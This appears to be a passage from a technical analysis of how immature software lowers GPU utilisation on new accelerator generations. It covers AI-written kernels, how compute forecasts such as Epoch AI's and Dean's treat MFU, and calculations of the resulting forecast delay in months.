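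Averages can also hide large slowdowns. *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) reports agent-written attention kernels that were on average 1.08 to 1.37 times as fast as existing ones on Blackwell, depending on the comparison, excluding a group of cases in which FlashAttention-4 is slow. But with long texts and dense attention, the Blackwell kernel spent a third more clock cycles on the same tensor core work. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the agents' kernel ran at 0.34 to 0.79 times the speed of existing kernels in several cases, including FP8 prefill.

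So a company that replaced its whole library with AI-written kernels would slow down some operations. But it can keep the old kernel wherever that is faster, so even uneven results are useful. Ye and colleagues build this choice into the software. Their agents first tune kernels for single matrix shapes, then write a dispatcher that picks one for each request. On a GB200, the resulting kernel collections for two classic machine-learning methods were 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as the baselines across more than 400 shapes.

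### When a chip has no example code

Language models learn to program mostly from existing code, and very little exists for a new chip. Models would therefore have learned the least about a chip in its first months, when users most need new kernels. The benchmark results give this argument some support. GPT-5.2's score fell by more than a quarter when it wasn't given instructions on the algorithm and hardware. Claude Opus 4.8's kernels were 1.7 times as fast when it was given an explanation of the expert's design.

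An agent can still look up or test what it has not memorised. The maker's documentation lists the new instructions, the compiler rejects illegal code, and timing shows which of two designs is faster. But ordinary compilers give poor feedback. If two groups of threads wait for each other forever, for example, the programmer sees only that the program hangs. CAKE's agents therefore use a language in which they declare each thread group, buffer and waiting point. Its compiler can check these declarations before the program runs and report which one is wrong.

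Ye and colleagues tested this on a kernel that assigns data points to the nearest of 1,024 cluster centres. The agents could not see any low-level code for the task. After 80 million tokens, the median result with CAKE was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned Triton kernel, compared with 0.93 times for agents that wrote CUDA directly. Each approach had only three runs and the ranges overlapped, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

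A stronger case is Kimi Delta Attention, a recent attention design from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents wrote a kernel for it that was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official one, without seeing the official code, and it worked in a full serving engine. New model designs can make software lag again on old chips, as DeepSeek V4 did. AI-written kernels already seem able to shorten this kind of lag.

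The evidence for new chips is indirect, because by August 2026 experts had been publishing Blackwell kernels for well over a year. CAKE's developers drew on such kernels to design its language, and they calibrated its speed estimates only for the B200 and H100. Such tools need new rules for each generation's instructions, so they can lag too. But the agents in *Ask, Don't Equip* did worst on Hopper, which has far more public code, so the amount of example code can't be the only factor.

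Rubin offers a cleaner test, since its first quarter of production shipments ended in October 2026. NVIDIA is best placed to benefit because it has the documentation, the compiler and test chips before its customers do. If its agents finish their work before launch, outsiders will see a smaller initial gap rather than a faster recovery.

### Python kernel languages

Better programming tools also shorten the lag for human engineers. The fastest kernels used to require C++ with fragments of PTX. In Triton, a programmer writes Python code that describes operations on whole tiles, and the compiler decides how to use threads and memory. This saves a lot of work, but on a new chip the programmer has to wait until the compiler uses the new features well, as happened with attention on the B200.

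CuTe DSL, NVIDIA's lower-level Python language, gives programmers direct control over the hardware. Zadouri and colleagues used it for FlashAttention-4 and report that kernels compile 20 to 30 times as fast as with the C++ templates of earlier versions. Faster compilation speeds up trial and error for both people and agents. Ye and colleagues object that CuTe DSL requires a difficult notation for the layout of data in memory, and that agents easily make mistakes in it. Gluon, an extension of Triton, offers a level of control between those of Triton and CuTe DSL.

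### From single kernels to whole systems

AI-written kernels have also reached production outside Google. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels in Triton and Gluon on its own. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut serving costs by 20%, so the same money buys 1.25 times as many tokens. OpenAI also built software to check the kernels' arithmetic.

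In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave a less flattering picture of agents that work without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. It varied widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
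| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figure for infrastructure comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and covers August to October. OpenAI warned that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Comparisons between types of task have the same problem, because researchers may delegate easy monitoring jobs but difficult serving jobs.

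The 25% success rate is compatible with the strong kernel results. A kernel has a precise specification and an automatic score, so a search can fail hundreds of times, as the one in *AVO* did, and still succeed. Serving code has to work with schedulers, caches and networks, and some faults appear only under real traffic. A person then has to find them, so an agent that fails three times out of four saves some work but also creates some.

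Much of the remaining lag is in this kind of software. On Blackwell racks, communication between GPUs and delays in launching kernels held back mixture-of-experts models more than any single slow kernel did. Ye and colleagues' results also show how a kernel's gain shrinks in a full system. Their agents cut the running time of one small matrix multiplication kernel by 18–23%. A serving engine that used the faster kernel produced up to 7.6% more tokens on one GPU, but had no measurable gain when four GPUs shared the model.

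### A one-off gain

If AI-written software raised the utilisation of training runs from 40% to 70%, the same chips would do 1.75 times as much useful work. The 70% figure is optimistic, since the best BF16 training results on the H100 were about 54%, which would give a factor of 1.35. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% could give a factor of at most 2.5.

The gain also happens only once. Epoch AI estimates that 8-bit peak compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so a factor of 1.75 equals about seven months of growth. A developer who made the improvement would be about seven months ahead of one who stayed at 40% utilisation, and the lead would be the same five years later. Usable compute would grow faster while utilisation was rising, then return to growing at the same rate as peak compute.

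Software falls behind again each time a new generation of chips launches, so AI could help every time, but the gains don't compound from one generation to the next. If utilisation would normally drop from 70% to 45% on a new chip and take a year to recover, agents that restored it in three months would avoid most of that year's loss. They would not raise utilisation above 70%, so the next drop would also start from 70%.

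A lasting change in the rate of progress would need improvements that keep building on each other. The Muon rearrangement is a small example because it reduces the number of operations. This counts as algorithmic efficiency, which is not limited by 100% utilisation. If AI systems kept finding such savings at a faster pace, or sped up chip design, effective compute would grow faster for as long as that continued.

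## How published compute forecasts treat utilisation

Few forecasters model software lag. Most assume that training reaches the same share of peak throughput every year and on every chip, usually 30% or 40%. Others measure chips by their peak throughput and leave utilisation out. The number format used for the peak matters as much as the percentage, because 40% of an FP8 peak is twice as much compute as 40% of a BF16 peak.

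### Estimates for past models

Many forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's records of past training runs. When Epoch AI has to estimate a run's compute from its hardware, it uses the chip's peak throughput in the number format used for training. If the format is unknown, Epoch AI's *AI training compute database* normally uses the 16-bit tensor core peak. For utilisation, Epoch AI takes the developer's figure or estimates one from comparable models of the same period, typically between 30% and 50%.

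This lets the assumption change over the years, but it doesn't help with a new chip, because in the chip's first months most comparable models will have trained on the previous generation, with mature software.

Assuming the wrong number format can distort a compute estimate more than assuming the wrong utilisation. In December 2024, NVIDIA's software trained GPT-3 in FP8 at 782 TFLOP/s per H100. An estimate that assumed BF16 and 40% utilisation would give 396 TFLOP/s, about half the true figure. In July 2025, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 606 TFLOP/s in FP8 on the GB200. The same assumptions would give 1,000 TFLOP/s, which is 1.65 times too high. Correcting the format to FP8 but keeping 40% utilisation would increase the error, giving 2,000 TFLOP/s.

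Epoch AI gives its most reliable estimates an error margin of a factor of 3 in either direction, and an estimate can get that rating even if it relies on a guess of 30–50% utilisation. This margin is reasonable for a database that covers many orders of magnitude, but a drop in utilisation at the start of a chip generation would hardly show up in the data.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, use the same database to estimate costs. They record utilisation where a model's original publication gives it. Their main method works from chip-hours, so when a run's chip-hours are known, its estimated cost doesn't depend on utilisation. They account for hardware progress through depreciation, which they base on the trend in 32-bit performance per dollar. They note that this leaves out the gains from narrower formats and treats hardware as improving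 continuously, when it improves in steps.

### Utilisation in the growth of training compute

Epoch AI has also tested whether rising utilisation helps explain the growth of training compute, which it estimates at 4.17× a year for leading models since 2018. It fitted an exponential trend to each of three factors and repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied. A factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly growth divided by the sum of the logarithms for all three.

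| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |

Only 22 of the models had utilisation figures. Among these, utilisation rose 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Adding it as a fourth factor would give it this share:

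log 1.1 / (log 1.41 + log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.1) ≈ 7%

The interval for that share runs from 0% to 12%. Epoch AI left utilisation out because both the sample and the trend were small.

The sample has other problems besides its size. Developers choose whether to publish their utilisation, and those with good results have more reason to do so. The 22 models span several years and chip generations, so a single trend line through them would average out any drop and recovery within a generation. The trend also can't continue for long, since utilisation that starts at 40% and grows 1.1× a year would pass 100% within ten years.

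A second check by Epoch AI is no more conclusive. For models with data on all three factors, the product of the factors grew 4.27× a year, not significantly different from the 4.17× for training compute. If utilisation had been rising, compute should have grown faster than the product. But a utilisation trend of 1.1× a year would make a difference of only about 0.4 between the two growth figures, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7. Some of the compute estimates were also calculated from an assumed utilisation, so they cannot be used to detect a trend in it.

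### Chip counts without utilisation

Estimates of each company's compute usually stop at H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on its peak 8-bit performance. For OpenAI, it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It uses NVIDIA's sales to infer which chips drew that power, and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

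Epoch AI's model assumes that chips go into operation between half a quarter and two quarters after NVIDIA books the sale, and its results reflect this uncertainty. The delay covers delivery and installation but not immature software.

A count in H100-equivalents is less sensitive to software lag than a count of raw operations, because it is accurate as long as the new chip achieves the same fraction of its peak performance as an H100. In July 2025, NVIDIA's software trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast on a GB200 as on an H100, so counting a GB200 as 2.53 H100s was 15% too high for that model. The error grows when a forecaster multiplies the count by a fixed utilisation that the new chips don't yet reach.

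Epoch AI's longer forecasts make the same conversion from power or chip supply. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of US data centres with 2 to 45 gigawatts could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. That range spans a factor of 100, while the choice between 30% and 50% utilisation changes the result by a factor of 1.7. To illustrate how long companies wait for more compute, Epoch AI assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 and 30% utilisation.

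### From biological anchors to AI 2027

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known older compute-based forecast. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an overview of a newer model by the AI Futures Project, Cotra estimated how much compute training a system comparable to the human brain would take, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

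A forecast of this type estimates when someone could afford the required compute, so it needs a price per useful operation, which depends on utilisation. A useful operation costs 3.3 times as much at 30% utilisation as it would at the chip's peak, and about 1.7 times as much at 60%. But uncertainty about the brain affected the forecasts far more. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used the brain as a yardstick decades earlier, moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method for estimating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

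By 2025, forecasters were trying to predict individual years, so factors of two mattered more. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the compute estimates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

Dean converts chips to H100 equivalents using "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak throughput multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (989 TFLOP/s × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 TFLOP/s × 8) formats. The choice of format does not matter as long as halving the bits doubles the peak, but this is not true of Rubin. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or 6 H100s. By NVIDIA's figures, it equals 4.0 H100s in BF16 and 8.8 in FP8.

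The forecast uses two different values for training utilisation. A chart of the leading company's compute assumes 40%, while the table of how the company spends it assumes 30% of the 16-bit peak in every period from 2024 to the end of 2027. The table's figure for 2025 is easy to check:

1 million H100s × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁸ operations

The scenario's training runs follow the same assumption. "Agent-1" trains from July 2025 to February 2026 on about 650,000 H100-equivalents, 40% of the leading company's chips. Its 4 × 10²⁷ operations imply a utilisation of about 30%.

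In those same months, NVIDIA's software for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 improved from 606 to 1,028 TFLOP/s. That is a rise from 12% to 21% of the chip's FP8 peak, well below Dean's assumption, or from 24% to 41% of its BF16 peak. A constant 30% of the 16-bit peak was therefore about right on average for a company that trained this kind of model in FP8, because the gain from the narrower format happened to offset the immature software. A company that trained in BF16 would not have had that gain.

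The constant 30% is harder to defend for 2027, because Dean expects post-training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. In reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text, and Dean assumes only 10% utilisation for serving. If half of the chip time in post-training went into generating text at 10% and all other training ran at 30%, average utilisation would fall from 26% in 2024 to about 21% in late 2027, even if the software were fully mature.

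Dean departs from peak throughput only when estimating how many AI researchers a company could run at once. There he counts memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, because bandwidth limits text generation. Other forecasters have reused his work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says its projections of global AI compute draw heavily on his.

The AI Futures Project's newer model, published in December 2025 and clarified in January 2026, extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete. It uses effective compute, with training compute as an input. The overview's limits on compute growth include chip production, investment and energy, all of which affect the number of chips. As in other forecasts calibrated on past models, a constant error in utilisation largely cancels out, but the error from a temporary drop in utilisation on new chips does not.

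| Estimate or forecast | Peak | Utilisation | Changes over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, past models | format used in training, or 16-bit | reported, otherwise usually 30–50% | varies by model |
| Epoch AI, growth of training compute | format used in training, or 16-bit | left out | 1.1× a year in 22 models |
| Epoch AI, company compute | 8-bit | none | no |
| Epoch AI, illustration of waiting times | 16-bit, rounded | 30% | no |
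| Dean, training | 16-bit | 30% or 40% | no |
| Dean, serving in 2024 | 16-bit | 10% | one year only |

### The dispute over constant MFU

Assuming a constant MFU seems safe if large training runs have always had about the same MFU. Whether they have was central to a discussion of a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues against claims that algorithms make training exponentially cheaper year after year. One of his categories is "optimizations", meaning work specific to a hardware setup, such as better kernels, narrower formats and better ways of dividing a model among chips. His first version put the gain from this category at up to 20×.

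A commenter replied that public data contradicted this, since MFU had varied by less than a factor of two in six years:

| Run | Year | Hardware | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39%, "BF16-equivalent" |

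The commenter wrote the reply largely with Anthropic's Claude, but the Llama 3.1 figures match Meta's report. The commenter also points out that tripling the speed of attention doesn't triple the speed of a whole training run, and that many optimisations help only with serving.

Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote the passage in February 2026. He now compares the engineers' work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which one has to run to stay in place. A company's MFU can stay the same from year to year while its engineers work hard to adapt their software to faster chips and larger clusters. He guesses that on fixed hardware the gain could still be 20× from a hasty first version, and perhaps 3× many months later. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

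The revised version fits the evidence better than either the original claim or the reply. Megatron-LM reached 30% of a V100's peak, or about 38 TFLOP/s, while Meta got 400 TFLOP/s from each H100, nearly 11 times as much. By the usual accounting, faster chips contributed a factor of 7.9 and higher MFU only about 1.4. But engineers had to write new software to get the 7.9-fold gain, as FlashAttention-2's poor utilisation on the H100 showed.

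The list also can't show whether software lags. Its values range from 30% to 55%, and the rise in GPT-3's utilisation on the H100 in 2024, from 34% to 54%, falls within that range. The runs come late in the life of their chips. The V100 was two years old when NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, and the H100 had been in use for more than a year when Meta trained Llama 3.1. None of the runs used Blackwell.

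MFU can hide the benefit of narrower formats. The label "BF16-equivalent" suggests that Meta trained Llama 4 in FP8, in which case 39% of the BF16 peak would be about 20% of the FP8 peak. When NVIDIA switched Llama 3 8B from BF16 to NVFP4, utilisation fell from 47% to 19%, but measured against the BF16 peak it would have risen to 74%. A forecaster who sees an MFU figure without the format can't tell whether the software got better or worse.

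Measured software gains on fixed hardware vary as widely as Byrnes's guesses, from 1.6× for GPT-3 on the H100 to almost 10× for JAX on the GB300. The largest gains come from software that barely worked at the start. For dense training, the public record contains no gain as large as 3× after the first year.

Other comments on the post, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, point to a difficulty in separating hardware progress from software progress. Each new chip has features that only new software can use, so whether the resulting speedup counts as better hardware or better software is partly a matter of convention.

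### How large the software share is

Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, tried to separate the speedup due to needing fewer operations from the speedup due to everything else, on fixed hardware. He used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, and used AI tools to estimate the number of operations behind each record. Between 2024 and 2026, almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations. Everything else, including higher utilisation and narrower number formats, contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

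The contest started from code that already used FlashAttention and fused kernels, on a chip whose software was nearly mature. It also runs on a single server, which avoids most of the communication problems that slow large clusters. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the first year of a new accelerator generation.

For the years before the contest, Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $50,000, with $672 for a replication in 2024. He attributes a factor of about 11 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to needing fewer operations, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the hardware.

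This estimate shows how easily the choice of peak can change such a result. Gundlach credits the H100 with 1,979 TFLOP/s, which is its dense FP8 peak or its BF16 peak with sparsity. If the replication used ordinary BF16, as was usual in 2024, the right peak is 989. Hardware then became only 5.5 times cheaper per operation, and the remainder doubles:

50,000 / (5.5 × 3 × 672) ≈ 4.5

The software share of the improvement would be twice as large, although neither training run has changed. Gundlach himself warns that prices and other inputs could be off by a factor of four.

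### Double counting

A forecast of effective compute should count each improvement as either physical compute or algorithmic efficiency, but not both. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* separates them by listing six reasons one laboratory's model might beat another's: cluster size, GPU performance, training time, hardware efficiency (for instance 40% MFU against 30%), algorithmic efficiency and data quality.

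Other studies count some utilisation gains as algorithmic progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, include FlashAttention, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) includes better ways of dividing a model among chips. Both are algorithms in the ordinary sense, but their gains belong under utilisation. A forecast that includes them in algorithmic progress and also lets utilisation rise will count them twice.

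A forecaster can count a speedup twice even when holding utilisation constant. Byrnes gives the example of a company that runs at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilisation falls to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. If the number of chips doubled, the company now does twice as much useful work. But a forecaster who doubles the compute at a constant 60%, and then counts the engineers' recovery from 40% to 60% as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, calculates a threefold increase.

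Byrnes suspects that this explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that innovations were improving efficiency by perhaps 4× a year. Amodei's examples include changes to a model's design and ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes considers 4× a year implausible over seven years, since it would compound to a factor of 16,000. As a commenter noted, however, Amodei was describing the current rate, and earlier rates may have been lower. Amodei did not say how much of the 4× came from better use of hardware, so nobody outside the company can remove the overlap.

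Byrnes's second example is a new chip that supports a narrower format. Engineers get the format to work, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, and someone records this as algorithmic progress. Whether this counts the gain twice depends on how the forecast measures chip performance. If it uses 8-bit peaks, the hardware figure already includes the benefit of FP8 but not that of FP4. If it uses BF16 peaks with a constant utilisation, the hardware figure includes neither benefit, and excluding them from algorithmic progress too would omit them from the forecast entirely.

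Estimates measured in operations avoid most of the problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) analysed over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months. A faster kernel doesn't change this number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) also counts operations, but disputes how to interpret such gains and attributes much of them to methods that help more at larger scale.

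Even here, a small part of the gain from rising utilisation can be counted as algorithmic progress. If analysts estimate compute from hardware and assume constant utilisation while true utilisation rises, they will underestimate the compute used by later models and overestimate how fast algorithms improved. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8 months, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8× a year. If utilisation rose 1.1× a year and every compute estimate had this flaw, the true rate would be about 2.6×. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate, whose 90% interval covers halving times of 2 to 22 months.

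### Tracking realised compute

Forecasters could track the useful operations that chips perform instead of their peak throughput. Ranking chips by peak throughput can put them in the wrong order, as it did for AMD's MI355X and the B200 when they served DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. Tracking realised throughput would also account for improvements that don't change the number of chips, such as faster training on GB200s that companies had already installed.

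The distinction also matters for policies that restrict compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* separates the total operations a project uses from the hardware capacity it needs at one time. For example, better ways of splitting a model among chips may take few operations to develop but many GPUs to test. A record of realised compute would track the operations, while chip counts come closer to measuring capacity.

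The main obstacle is that realised utilisation figures are mostly private. Chip makers publish peak throughput, and researchers can estimate chip numbers from sales, spending and electricity use. But only the company that runs the chips knows their utilisation, and it has little reason to disclose it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* can estimate OpenAI's share of the world's chips from outside, but outsiders have no comparable way to estimate how well OpenAI's kernels run, and public benchmarks provide only some of the missing information.

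A chip's realised throughput also varies with the model it runs and, in serving, with the speed each user gets. A global total of realised compute would therefore change whenever companies moved chips from training to serving, even if the hardware and software stayed the same. Peak throughput stays fixed, which is an advantage when comparing chip stocks across companies and years.

Forecasters could keep counting chips by peak throughput in a stated format and apply a separate utilisation estimate for each generation and type of work, starting low and rising as the software matures. Epoch AI already handles the delay between a chip's sale and its first use this way, with a range instead of a single number. The dated results for the H100 and GB200 are enough to set a rough range for training. For models whose parameters and training tokens are public, forecasters can check the utilisation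 estimate against the number of operations the run actually took.

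## A calculation of how far the lag moves a forecast

Software lag typically pushes back the dates in a forecast of training compute by a few months. The length of the delay depends on how much faster mature software is than current software and on how quickly compute is growing. The delays and fleet averages below are original calculations based on published measurements.

| Accelerator | Workload | First measurement | Later measurement | Months between | Ratio |
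|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Attention, forward pass | about 35% of peak (July 2023) | 75% (July 2024) | 12 | about 2× |
| H100 | Training GPT-3 in BF16 | 34% (January 2024) | 54% (December 2024) | 11 | 1.6× |
| H100 | Training GPT-3 in FP8 | 29.5% (January 2024) | 39.5% (December 2024) | 11 | 1.3× |
| H100 | Training Llama 3 8B | 13,555 tokens/s (September 2024) | 14,451 (November 2025) | 14 | 1.07× |
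| B200 | Attention, average of 24 cases | 1,185 TFLOP/s (March 2026) | about 1,270 (September 2026) | 6 | 1.07× |
| GB200 | Training Llama 3 70B | 4,066 tokens/s (July 2025) | 4,357 (early 2026) | about 7 | 1.07× |
| GB200 | Training DeepSeek-V3 | 606 TFLOP/s (July 2025) | 1,280 (June 2026) | 11 | 2.1× |
| GB300 | Training DeepSeek-V3 with JAX | 418 tokens/s (January 2026) | 4,082 (mid-2026) | about 5 | 9.8× |
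| GB300 | Serving DeepSeek R1 | 2,907 tokens/s (September 2025) | about 7,800 (April 2026) | 7 | 2.7× |
| MI355X | Serving DeepSeek V4 | 169 tokens/s (2 May 2026) | 2,162 (21 May 2026) | 0.6 | 12.8× |

NVIDIA measured all the training results itself.

The ratio depends mostly on how good the software was at the first measurement. In the three cases with a ratio of 1.07, engineers had already done most of the work on the software by then. JAX on the GB300 and SGLang on the MI355X could barely run the model at first. Even for mature software, the ratio varies with the test. The kernel by Stashuk and colleagues was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average in the 24 cases, but 24.4% faster in the backward pass of another benchmark.

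The table covers public software. A laboratory that writes its own kernels may start with higher performance and gain less, while users of standard frameworks can lag for longer. Modular, a company that sells AI infrastructure software, notes that many frameworks are still upgrading from FlashAttention-2. Serving gains tend to be larger than training gains because delays between kernels take up a larger share of the running time when batches are small, and because new model designs are often released before anyone has written kernels for them.

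GPT-3 in BF16 is the most useful case for a forecast of training compute because it covers a whole training step and has clear dates. However, its 34% figure dates from about a year after the H100's deployment, so the first users may have lost more.

### From utilisation to months

Suppose that with mature software, a company's training compute would grow by a factor g each year. With immature software it gets only part of that compute, the same amount that mature software would have delivered some time earlier. That time is the delay:

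g^delay = mature utilisation / current utilisation

delay in years = ln(mature utilisation / current utilisation) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models grows 4.17× a year. With the GPT-3 figures, this gives:

ln(54 / 34) / ln(4.17) = 0.463 / 1.428 ≈ 0.32 years

A run with the January 2024 software was therefore about four months behind a run with mature software. The delay is shorter when compute grows faster, because the company makes up the missing operations sooner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The table below also includes two lower rates that Epoch AI estimated from chip sales. They apply if a company's training compute grows no faster than its stock of chips.

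| Case | Ratio | Delay at 2.5× a year | At 3.3× | At 4.17× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B on the GB200 | 1.07 | 0.9 months | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 in FP8 on the H100 | 1.34 | 3.8 months | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3 in BF16 on the H100 | 1.59 | 6.1 months | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200 | 2.11 | 9.8 months | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

The last row overstates the loss for a long run, because software improves during the run. A company that trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s from July 2025 to February 2026, and installed each new version of NVIDIA's software, would have averaged about 920 TFLOP/s per GPU. The June 2026 speed is 1.39 times that, a gap that corresponds to a delay of less than three months rather than six.

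### Fleets that mix old and new chips

The delay is smaller for a company's whole fleet, because only the newest generation runs immature software. That software also matures from the generation's launch, so chips bought later start with a better version. A GB200 installed in June 2026 could train DeepSeek-V3 on its first day at 2.1 times the speed of a GB200 in July 2025.

If new chips at 34% utilisation supply half of a fleet's peak throughput and old chips at 54% supply the other half, the average is:

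0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 54% = 44%

With mature software throughout, the fleet would do 54 / 44 ≈ 1.23 times as much useful work. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The delay is then:

ln(54 / 44) / ln(3.3) ≈ 0.17 years

That is about two months, or between 1.7 and 2.5 months across the interval. Epoch AI fitted the growth rate to quarterly sales rather than to chips in operation, but the two grow at the same rate if growth is steady. According to Epoch AI, though, growth in quarterly additions slowed from roughly 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024. At 2.5× a year, the delay is 2.7 months.

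Epoch AI's sales estimates also show when new chips made up half of the fleet. The shares below include all the NVIDIA chips in its data, which start in 2022, and weight each chip by its peak 8-bit performance.

| End of | Blackwell's share of NVIDIA capacity sold |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11% |
| March 2025 | 29% |
| June 2025 | 42% |
| September 2025 | 54% |

A company that bought chips in the same proportions would have ended up with about the same mix. Epoch AI assumes this for OpenAI, which mostly rents chips on long contracts, so it keeps them for several years.

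Two months is probably too high for Blackwell. Chips go into operation between half a quarter and two quarters after the sale, so the installed fleet reached its halfway point sometime between about October 2025 and February 2026. By then, DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB200 with NVIDIA's software ran at roughly 80% of its June 2026 speed. If half of a fleet runs at 80% of its mature speed and the other half at full speed, the fleet loses 10% of its throughput, which moves a forecast by about one month.

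The old chips may not be running at full speed either. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 368 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 in March 2026, up 66% from July 2025. The July figure was therefore about 222 TFLOP/s, and the GB200's 606 TFLOP/s was 2.7 times as high. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so moving to the new chips didn't lower average utilisation for this model. The software was immature on both chips because the model's design was new.

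### Why a constant lag leaves growth unchanged

If average utilisation stays at 44% instead of 54%, the fleet's useful work is lower in every year, but it still grows as fast as peak capacity. In the table, peak capacity starts at 100 and grows 3.3× a year.

| Year | Peak capacity | Useful work at 54% | Useful work at 44% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 54 | 44 | 2 months |
| 1 | 330 | 178 | 145 | 2 months |
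| 2 | 1,089 | 588 | 479 | 2 months |
| 3 | 3,594 | 1,941 | 1,581 | 2 months |

The lag can still distort growth over a single year. If average utilisation falls from 54% to 44% in one year and recovers in the next, useful work grows 2.7× and then 4.1×, although peak capacity grows 3.3× both times. Extrapolating from either year would give the wrong growth rate.

OpenAI's growth in 2025 shows how much the lag could matter. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power that year and that its computing power grew even more, about 4×, because newer chips do more operations per watt. More efficient chips therefore contributed a factor of 1.33, based on their rated performance. If utilisation had fallen from 54% to 44%, that factor would have been 1.09.

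The lag changes the growth rate while the lag itself, or the time between generations, is changing. A simple model for estimating the size of this effect assumes that peak capacity grows 3.3× a year, companies buy only the newest generation and never retire a chip, and utilisation on a new generation jumps from 34% to 54% when the lag ends. Under these assumptions, the newest generation makes up 1 − 3.3^(−t) of the fleet's peak capacity t years after its launch, or 70% after one year.

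| Time between generations | Software lag | Average utilisation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 53.7% | 2 days |
| 2 years | 1 year | 49.8% | 0.8 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 41.6% | 2.6 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 45.7% | 1.7 months |

If NVIDIA moved from a two-year to a one-year cycle and the lag stayed at one year, the average delay would grow by about a month. Useful work would grow more slowly during the change and then return to its old growth rate. The model assumes that software work starts over with every generation, which overstates the effect for chips like the GB300, since it could reuse much of the GB200's software.

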